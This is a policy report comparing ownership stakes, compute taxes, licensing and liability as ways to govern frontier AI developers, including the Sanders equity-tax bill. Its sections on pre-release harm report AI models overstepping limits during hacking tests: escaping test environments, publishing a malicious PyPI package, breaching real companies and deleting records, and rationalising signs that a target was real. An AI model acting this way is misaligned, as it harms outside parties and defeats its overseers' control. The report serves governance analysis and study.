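# Public control of frontier AI: ownership stakes, compute taxes, licensing and liability compared

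## The four levers and where each stands at the end of 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write, reason, produce software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes them as systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so which models count changes as the technology advances. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of these companies at roughly five. In the United States, the ones most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

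Governments have four main levers for controlling frontier AI companies. They can own part of a company, tax the computing power it uses, require it to have a licence, or make it pay for the harm it causes. Governments have used these levers on other industries for decades, though rarely all four at once on the same company.

### Who decides today

Companies mostly control frontier AI themselves. Senior managers decide how much computing power to use to train a model and when to sell access to it. Internal safety teams test the model for dangerous abilities and advise the managers. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the managers, and investors can press for or against their decisions. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he has the final say.

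Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the safety teams' advice has. OpenAI told the British government in 2023 that its release decisions went through a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft, then its largest investor. Narayanan and colleagues point out that this process covered decisions about releasing models but not the earlier ones about training them. OpenAI has since disbanded the team then responsible for keeping very powerful systems in line with human intentions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

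In the same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Investors do not set release dates, but investment on this scale makes delaying a release expensive.

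The White House has so far asked the companies to tighten their own checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

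According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. An auditor hired on these terms can tell a board that a model is unsafe, but the company still decides whether to release it.

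### What the levers are

An **ownership stake** makes the government a shareholder. Shares usually carry a claim on profits and a vote, and a government can hold one without much of the other. Alaska's public wealth fund invests part of the state's oil income in shares of many companies and pays residents a yearly dividend, without trying to run any of the companies. A golden share instead gives the state a veto over specified company decisions, whatever the share's financial size. Supporters of a national AI fund cite Alaska and Norway, but Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that normally feed such funds. The objection has some force, because Alaska's fund converts a resource the state already controls into a spread of investments, whereas an AI fund would concentrate public money in a handful of firms that the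 same government has to regulate.

A **compute tax** falls on the chips, computing time or electricity that developers use to train or run AI models. It works like fuel duty, which leads people to drive a little less but doesn't regulate how they drive. Economists call a tax corrective, or Pigouvian, if its rate equals the harm the activity does to other people. This approach suits fuel because each litre burned releases about the same pollution. It suits computing power less well because a carefully tested model and a recklessly developed one can use the same number of chips.

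Under a **licensing regime**, a developer may not train, use or release a model without official approval. New medicines are the standard example, since a manufacturer must show a regulator its trial results before selling them. The effect of a licence depends heavily on which step needs approval. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. A licence required only for public release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

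A **liability rule** makes a company pay the people it harms. The two main versions are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, as when a driver runs a red light. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Demolition firms that use explosives commonly face strict liability, because blasting is dangerous even when they do everything right. Legislators can also set a liability cap, a legal maximum on what the company can owe, and victims bear any losses above it.

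These four levers are not the only options. Researchers writing about "soft nationalization" had earlier listed thirteen groups of levers that Washington might use gradually as its security concerns grew, including closer oversight, control of computing power, shareholding and special taxes. They thought an outright takeover of the industry was unlikely. They distinguished owning a frontier developer from controlling it, and thought the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

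### Before or after harm, by command or by price

The levers differ mainly in timing and method. A lever can act before anyone is hurt or only afterwards. It can work by command, where officials tell the company what it must or may not do, or by price, where they attach a cost to the activity or its results and let the company decide how to respond.

| Lever | When it acts | How it acts | Who chooses the safeguards |
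|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership stake | Before harm | By command if the shares carry real votes or a veto; otherwise by neither | Managers, subject to the state's vote |
| Compute tax | Before harm | By price | Managers |
| Licensing regime | Before harm | By command | Officials |
| Liability rule | After harm | By price | Managers, with a court judging the result |

The case for imposing liability after harm occurs is that officials don't have to predict the harm. Suppose a chemical plant has a one in a hundred chance each year of a leak that would do $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If the owner must pay for any leak, it has a financial reason to install, before any leak happens, a safeguard that removes the risk for less than $5 million a year, and no official needs to know which safeguard that is.

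Liability gives an owner too little reason to prevent harm that the owner could not fully pay for. If the whole business is worth $50 million, a court can collect no more than that. The owner's expected loss then drops to $500,000 a year, so the owner would lose money by buying a $2 million safeguard, even though it would save the neighbours $5 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Firms worth a trillion dollars could pay for ordinary accidents, but they plainly could not pay for the disasters Anthropic warned its investors about, which might also leave no court to sue in. This is the main argument for having at least one lever that acts before a disaster.

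Licensing depends on officials having the expertise to judge models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a proposed release gate, which would require a model to pass an official assessment before release, would constrain developers only as far as the agency had the capacity to enforce it. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An understaffed licensing office either approves models without adequate review or delays all of them, including the safe ones.

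A compute tax requires less of officials, but it directly affects only the amount of computing used. A developer could pay the tax in full and still skip the safety tests.

### Where each lever stands in December 2026

**Ownership** is still only a proposal, and no law has been passed. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports interest from President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund. OpenAI has suggested donating shares to such a fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

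**Compute taxes** have the least precedent of the four levers. Governments that tax the industry's computing power mostly do so by taxing data centres' property, equipment or electricity use, regardless of what the machines compute. Many US states instead waive sales tax on data-centre equipment to attract construction. The Sanders bill is legally a tax, but companies would pay it in shares, so it belongs with ownership stakes.

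**Licensing** is de facto, meaning that developers need official consent although no law requires it. A June order set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same month, an export-control directive barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. Three bills in Congress would write some power to block dangerous models into law. Several states, including California and New York, have passed lighter laws that mainly require developers to write and publish safety plans.

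**Liability** rests mostly on general law on negligence and defective products. One of the three pending bills, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Why the comparison matters now

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and proposals that used to be made one at a time are now being made together. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms, a form of liability, with a power to block unsafe models, a form of licensing. The draft would also override state AI laws. But in the same month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations, urged the Senate to let government set binding safety standards and leave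 states free to add their own. President Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, can still veto legislation.

Recent history gives some reason to doubt that the stronger versions will pass. OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, but the political mood then turned. CSIS found that the heaviest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, the best known of the heavy bills, in September 2024. But the CSIS analysis ends in June 2026, before the worst of the hacking incidents came to light and before the election result. Hashim and colleagues judge two of the bills now under consideration to be the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

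The levers also depend on one another, which is a reason to assess them together. A licence condition, for example, is not binding in practice unless someone can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, and that the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable standard.

One of the two most important questions for a legislator choosing among the four levers is how much safety-relevant influence each one gives. Safety-relevant influence is the power to change a developer's decision about training, testing, securing, using, releasing or withdrawing a model in a way that alters the risk of harm. Revenue alone does not count, so a public fund that collects dividends but never votes has no such influence, however large its holdings.

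The other question is how easily officials could use the lever to politicise model behaviour, that is, to change what a model says or does for partisan or self-serving reasons. A power strong enough to stop a dangerous release is also strong enough to hold back a harmless one until its answers please the official in charge. Suspicion of this could already arise in Washington. Basu calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", and the administration whose supporters dislike him also reviews his company's models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for evaluating them. None of this shows that officials have judged Anthropic's models unfairly, but an outsider who suspected a political decision had no published standard to check it against.

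## Deciding which company decisions the public needs to influence

A company makes many decisions about a model between ordering the chips for it and switching it off. Public debate is mostly about the release, but a model can do harm before then, and a slow response to an incident after release can make the harm worse. The eight decisions that matter most for safety come in roughly this order.

1. Starting a training run. The company commits chips, money and months of work before anyone knows quite what the new model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments first ask for notice of the largest runs, then for a risk assessment, and in time perhaps require approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches. Approving a run would not settle everything, because a company can go on to develop several products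 from the same base model.
2. Testing. The company chooses which dangers to look for, who does the looking, and which other computers the model can reach in the meantime.
3. Securing the model's files. A trained model is a set of very large files of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for these files. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached the third, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs.
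4. Using the model inside the company. Staff can set a new model to work on the company's own code and research before any customer sees it. The safeguards that OpenAI describes for its GPT-6 Astra model include an alignment evaluation, a check on whether a model behaves as its makers intend, which can block this internal use.
5. Releasing the model. The company picks the customers and the features as well as the date. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).
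6. Responding to an incident. The company decides how hard to investigate, what to shut down and whom to tell. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, until a week after it happened.
7. Withdrawing the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying a downloadable model in 2025. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported.
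8. Setting the pace of development. This decision runs alongside all the others. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so safety measures slow development even when nothing is on hold.

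### Harm before release

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 all happened during tests of its models' hacking ability. An outside partner built the exercises, each of which required the model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

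Anthropic gives the details in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a throwaway email service, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository where most Python software comes from) and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its user data in bulk and deleted records.

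The open connection was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic had blamed the break-ins mainly on the faulty set-up. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, and concluded that the model tended to explain such signs away and would risk real harm to finish its task. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may not reliably predict what they would do on real systems.

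A legislator responding to these events could easily make matters worse. A law that required more tests for dangerous abilities, but let companies decide how to isolate the test machines, would create more chances for the same accident. A duty to report incidents would not, on its own, have told officials much at first. The earliest of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. The company found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, a research group that has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. Its checks before release had not led it to expect behaviour this serious.

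Tests run by a government can go wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident reported in August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, in which its internet access was intentional.

This is mostly Anthropic's own account. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company puts on its products, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. So the break-ins don't show that testing is the most dangerous stage. But outsiders lost data during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, and public controls that start at release can't protect outsiders during those tests.

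### A release that OpenAI stopped by itself

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to what a user had authorised and telling the user what work it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) noted that the company had not said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements.

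OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, leaves such decisions to the company's leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. Public officials have no role in the process.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. A company has a strong financial reason to have the best model on the market. Some users had already promised to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, have even more reason to hurry. Despite this pressure, OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its developer conference. Some people will suspect a publicity stunt, but Jackson points to signs that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

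One good decision is weak evidence about the next one. Outsiders hear about the models a company publicly shelves but not about the borderline ones it approves. On the same day as the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models had. The two Astra models may have differed enough to deserve different treatment, but OpenAI set the standard that one passed and the other failed, and no outsider could make it use a higher one.

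### Five tests for a lever

Narayanan and colleagues compared proposals for governing AI by asking why to govern, what to govern, who does it and how. They accepted that timing matters but left out when to govern, because few proposals discussed the order of their measures. After the break-ins, legislators have to consider timing too. Five questions are worth asking about any form of public control: which company decisions it influences, whether it acts in time, what information officials get from it, whether it binds the company, and who exercises it.

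Answering the first question means going through the eight decisions and marking the ones the lever could change. A power over release, for example, leaves decisions about training and internal use to the company.

The timing of public influence has to suit the decision. Officials could take weeks over a training run, since companies plan one well ahead, but they have almost no time during a break-in. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. No ministry works that fast, so the public can influence such decisions only beforehand, by requiring the monitoring and checking that it works.

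Access to information matters because officials can't order a company to fix a defect they don't know about. Companies hold nearly all the evidence about their models and mostly decide who sees it. METR's agreement gives it wide access to Anthropic's records and staff, but only for eight weeks at first. An extension requires Anthropic's consent, which an inspector with a legal right of entry would not need.

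A form of public control is binding if the company must comply even when complying is expensive. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is not binding, because it creates no legal duty. A law can also fail to bind a company if the penalty for breaking it is smaller than the profit from doing so.

The last question, who exercises the lever, has the most bearing on political misuse. It might be a minister, an independent regulator, a fund manager or a judge. A judge usually has to give reasons and the losing side can appeal, whereas a minister with a private veto may be able to use it with just a phone call.

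### An invented developer with a defective model

In a hypothetical example, a frontier developer worth $900 billion has trained a model using $3 billion of computing power. Shortly before release, its staff find a defect. Fixing it would take three months and cost the company $4 billion in lost profit. Without the fix, the model would have a 2% chance of doing $500 billion of harm to people outside the company. The fix would cut that chance to 0.2%.

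| | Release now | Fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $10bn | $1bn |
| Lost profit | $0 | $4bn |
| Total cost to society | $10bn | $5bn |
| Cost to a developer that bears none of the harm | $0 | $4bn |

The fix lowers expected harm by $9 billion and costs $4 billion, which leaves society $5 billion better off. A developer that bears none of the harm would lose $4 billion by making it, so it skips the fix. The developer would break even only if it bore about 44% of the harm (4 divided by 9). The company has already spent the $3 billion on computing power, so that money should not affect its choice.

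Now suppose officials also ask the same developer to make its model answer a contested political question their way, such as whether the government's tariffs have raised prices. Changing the answer would cost the company almost nothing, but refusing could cost it $4 billion in profit, because an official could hold up the release for three months.

A good form of public control lets officials secure a safety fix but not a political change to what a model says. That requires limits on what officials may ask for and how they must justify it. An outside expert can check the claim about harm behind the fix, but the political request has no comparable support. Weakening officials' power overall would not work, because the fix costs the company more and is the request it would refuse first. Banning officials from affecting anything a model says would go too far, because it would also block a rule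 against giving out instructions for a biological weapon, which few people would call partisan.

### What the example leaves out

No real developer knows that its risk is 2%. If the fix always removes nine tenths of the risk, it is worth $4 billion only when the chance of harm without it is above roughly 0.9%. At 0.5%, the fix would prevent $2.25 billion of expected harm, and releasing the model immediately would be better. Careful engineers could easily disagree by that much. In August 2026, after testing Astra, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of danger on its own scale for cyberattacks.

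Anthropic faced a choice similar to the invented one when it trained Mythos 5, and the risk was hard to see. It made one version with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task, and one without them. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

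The example also leaves out harm before release. A defective model that stays in the company for three more months still runs on the company's computers while staff work on it, and the break-ins show that this is also risky.

The largest omission is races between companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Suppose the invented developer would permanently lose its customers to a rival during the delay, raising the cost of the fix from $4 billion to $10 billion. Even a developer that had to bear all of the harm would then release the model unfixed, because the fix would save it only $9 billion. Yet much of that $10 billion would go to the rival, so the fix might still be good for society. If the rival's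 model had the same defect, delaying only one of the models would prevent much less harm.

A requirement that bound both companies at once would remove most of this problem, and both have asked for something like it. Anthropic supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of development. OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

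## Choosing the size, votes and management of a public stake

A government that wants to own part of a frontier developer has to decide how to get the shares, how many to take, what votes they carry, and who casts those votes and under what instructions. Public debate has mostly been about the number of shares. The instructions matter at least as much, because a fund told only to maximise its returns would vote to release the invented developer's defective model.

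### A gift, a swap or a tax

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* valued the stake at roughly $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. It would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI later sought. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the talks were at a very early stage and OpenAI hoped that other developers would give similar stakes.

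A gift costs taxpayers nothing, and the company has no reason to fight it in court. But the company chooses what to give, and it may want something in return. At the time of the offer, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. An official who can delay a release can also pressure the company by hinting that a donation would speed it up.

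In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in return for subsidies, most of which Intel was already due under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) recounts an objection from two former officials who ran the subsidy programme, that a company that has to hand over shares for its grant may end up with higher costs than rivals that get theirs free. Frontier developers have no comparable grants to convert, and Axios concluded that a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress.

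Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose in *Sharing the Algorithm* that AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund. This takes no cash, so even a company that has never made a profit, and therefore owes no income tax, could pay. Foreign investors would also bear part of the tax, because the new shares reduce the value of every existing shareholder's stake.

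The two law professors considered several kinds of share. A company could issue the same mix of shares it already has, or create a special share whose terms, such as board seats and votes, the law would set. It could also move its AI business into a separate entity and give the fund a stake in that. A separate entity would make it easier for the company to cheat the fund by moving profits elsewhere, because no outside investor would hold the same shares as the fund and watch for this.

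Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted to charge the tax only once, to avoid eventually giving the government a controlling interest. They also expected owners to sue. If a court ruled that the tax was a taking of property, the government would owe the owners the market value of the shares, and so would have bought the shares rather than taxed them. But a tax that Congress sets for a whole class of companies leaves officials less room for private bargaining than a gift or a swap does.

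### Whether a 50% tax yields half the company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day (BillTrack50, 2026). In a later article, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) say that the bill adopted their framework, though its rate is far higher than a stake short of control would require. If the bill isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

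The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". AI services means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year. The tax reaches well beyond frontier developers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) named Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies it would cover, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) added Tesla and Dell. A half stake in Dell would bring in money but give the public no say over when OpenAI releases a model.

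Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. After that, the AI company could not run another kind of business, lend to one, share directors with one or belong to one. Google's parent company, for example, could not keep its AI business as a subsidiary. Axios compared this to separating companies' online and offline businesses in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense.

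The bill's 50% rate means that the Treasury must hold half of all the shares *after* the company has paid, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. Issuing only 50 would give the Treasury 50 of 150 shares, or a third. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a conservative think tank, interprets the rate the same way.

| | Private holders' shares | Treasury's shares | Treasury's part |
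|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| If the company issued only 50 new shares | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| What the bill requires | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After the company pays its staff 20 more shares | 120 | 120 | 50% |

The last row follows from a clause that requires the company, whenever it later creates new shares, including shares for employees, to issue the same number to the Treasury. To give the public a fraction *f* of a company, the company must issue *f*/(1 − *f*) new shares for each old one, which is one new share for a 50% stake and about 0.053 for a 5% stake. With a 50% stake, an investor who owned 10% of the company before the tax would own 5% afterwards. Many of those investors are pension funds, as Axios pointed out, so some of the cost would fall on the people the bill is meant to help.

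The bill also requires the company to issue each class of share in proportion, which matters where founders have extra votes. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founder's shares with ten votes each, making 280 votes. If it paid the tax with 100 ordinary shares, the Treasury would own half the company but cast only 100 of 380 votes, about 26%. Under the bill, the Treasury would receive 80 ordinary shares and 20 founder's shares, giving it half the company and half the votes (280 of 560). A founder who held all 20 original founder's shares would drop from 71% of the votes to 36%.

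### Passive, voting and veto stakes

The government's stake in Intel gave it almost no say over how the company runs its business. The government became a passive owner, with no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on shareholder matters, with limited exceptions. The public still made a large gain on paper. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios, during a general rise in chip stocks.

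A 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms would have the same effect. Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5% holder can change the result of a vote only when the other shareholders are almost evenly split.

A fund with exactly half the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority. It can't pass a proposal that every other shareholder votes against, but many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win. Under the Sanders bill, it would also fill as many board seats as its shares entitled it to. Those directors could press for a new chief executive, ask to see internal safety reports and vote on the company's largest spending plans. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count early access to information as an advantage of owners over regulators, and they are right that a director can learn of a problem before the company has to tell any official.

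But shareholders and directors vote only on matters brought to them, and most of the eight decisions described earlier usually aren't. A very large training run might reach the board because of its cost, but managers choose how to isolate a test machine and, at OpenAI, when to release a model. A public director would have had no vote on the release of GPT-6 Astra, but could have questioned it afterwards and perhaps helped to remove the people responsible.

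A list of reserved matters would close much of this gap. A legislator could require the public shareholder's consent before a developer does any of the following:

- starts a training run above a set amount of computing power
- uses a model internally after it has failed a test for dangerous abilities
- releases such a model, or publishes its weights
- restarts work after a serious incident
- weakens its written safety policy.

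The Sanders bill has no such list of reserved matters. The fund could try to use its votes to write one into each company's rules, but it would have only half the votes, one short of a majority. Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the "limited governance rights" in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal are too weak and that the government needs a golden share. A golden share can cover the whole list without giving the state any profits. Shareholder votes are too slow to help during a break-in, so the list should also cover changes to a company's monitoring.

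### Who votes, and under what mandate

The Sanders bill would put all the shares under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members from lists of candidates, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats: the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the vice-chair and the members for fund management and privacy.

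Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one within five years of leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes at least once a quarter.

No more than four of the seven members may belong to the same party, but this safeguard is weaker than it looks because the minority leaders don't draw up any lists of candidates. When one party runs both chambers, as the Democrats will from January, its leaders would choose all the candidates and could pick independents who share their views for the other three seats. The bill also doesn't stagger the terms, so all seven seats would come up at about the same time and a single president could fill them all.

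The mandate has five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors would have to advance these goals even when doing so cost the company money. Other shareholders could not sue them for it, whereas under ordinary company law directors can face lawsuits for sacrificing shareholders' interests. The fund may therefore consider harm to people outside the company. But because the bill does not rank the goals, one director could lawfully support a three-month safety delay to protect the public while another lawfully opposed it to protect jobs.

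The bill does not limit what the fund's directors may ask a company to do about a model's answers. A director who believed a chatbot's explanation of tariffs was hurting American workers could press the company to change it, then claim the law's protection for having advanced worker welfare.

Another clause forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This is a reasonable concern. American Action Forum points out that federal law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when all the fund's directors have the same goals. But the clause would also restrict the fund where joint ownership could be most useful. A fund that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic might stop a race between them by delaying a defective model at each company at the same time,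 and a court could easily treat that as coordination. A legislator who wanted the fund to slow a race would have to add a safety exception.

### Where the yearly payment would come from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, enough for more than $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which would cover those payments. But the fund would own only half of each company, and every share of the same class earns the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive that much.

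Most frontier developers are far from that. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*).

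Selling shares would raise cash but give up the votes attached to them. Roll Call and Axios both reported that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill's wording is looser and bars only payouts that would "require" a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested that a fund could borrow against its shares, which works as long as the shares hold their value. Avi-Yonah raises the possibility of using a golden share to force a dividend, but he thinks that fits badly with Bearer-Friend and Polcz's aim of relying on ordinary company rules.

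A yearly payout could also affect safety by making commissioners reluctant to vote for an expensive delay. Sanders's bill cites Alaska's dividend as a model, and that dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Voters who had come to expect a yearly cheque would notice a similar drop.

The developers have mostly talked about sharing money. OpenAI's 5%, at the March valuation and the same payout rate, would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 for each American. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a much broader Public Wealth Fund, which The Decoder reported would hold diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and the rest of the economy. Tech Policy Press criticised the mechanisms as vague, and the paper itself described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

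Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*), and the Sanders bill quotes the company's aim for such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread wealth. That suggests some influence over the sector, which OpenAI's offer does not. In a June essay, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about taxes on AI companies, a higher tax on capital gains and investment accounts for every citizen. In July, Freifeld and Alper of Reuters cited an unnamed source who said that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a government stake. Anthropic declined to comment.

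### The three-month delay from a shareholder's side

For the hypothetical developer, the three-month fix costs $4 billion in lost profit and prevents $9 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A fund with 5% of the shares would lose $0.2 billion from the delay, and a fund with 50% would lose $2 billion. Either fund would vote against the fix if it had to consider only its own returns, because the developer and its shareholders bear none of the harm.

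If the mandate instead requires the fund to count some of the harm to outsiders, a 5% fund would want the fix once it counted more than about 2% of that harm (0.2 ÷ 9), and a 50% fund once it counted more than about 22% (2 ÷ 9). A larger stake gives the fund more power to obtain the fix, but also a stronger financial reason not to want it.

| Stake | Fund's loss from the delay | Share of outsiders' harm it must count to want the fix | Can it obtain the fix? |
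|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 5% | $0.2bn | 2% | No |
| Voting 5% | $0.2bn | 2% | Only if most other shareholders agree |
| Voting 50% | $2bn | 22% | Usually, if the release reaches the board |
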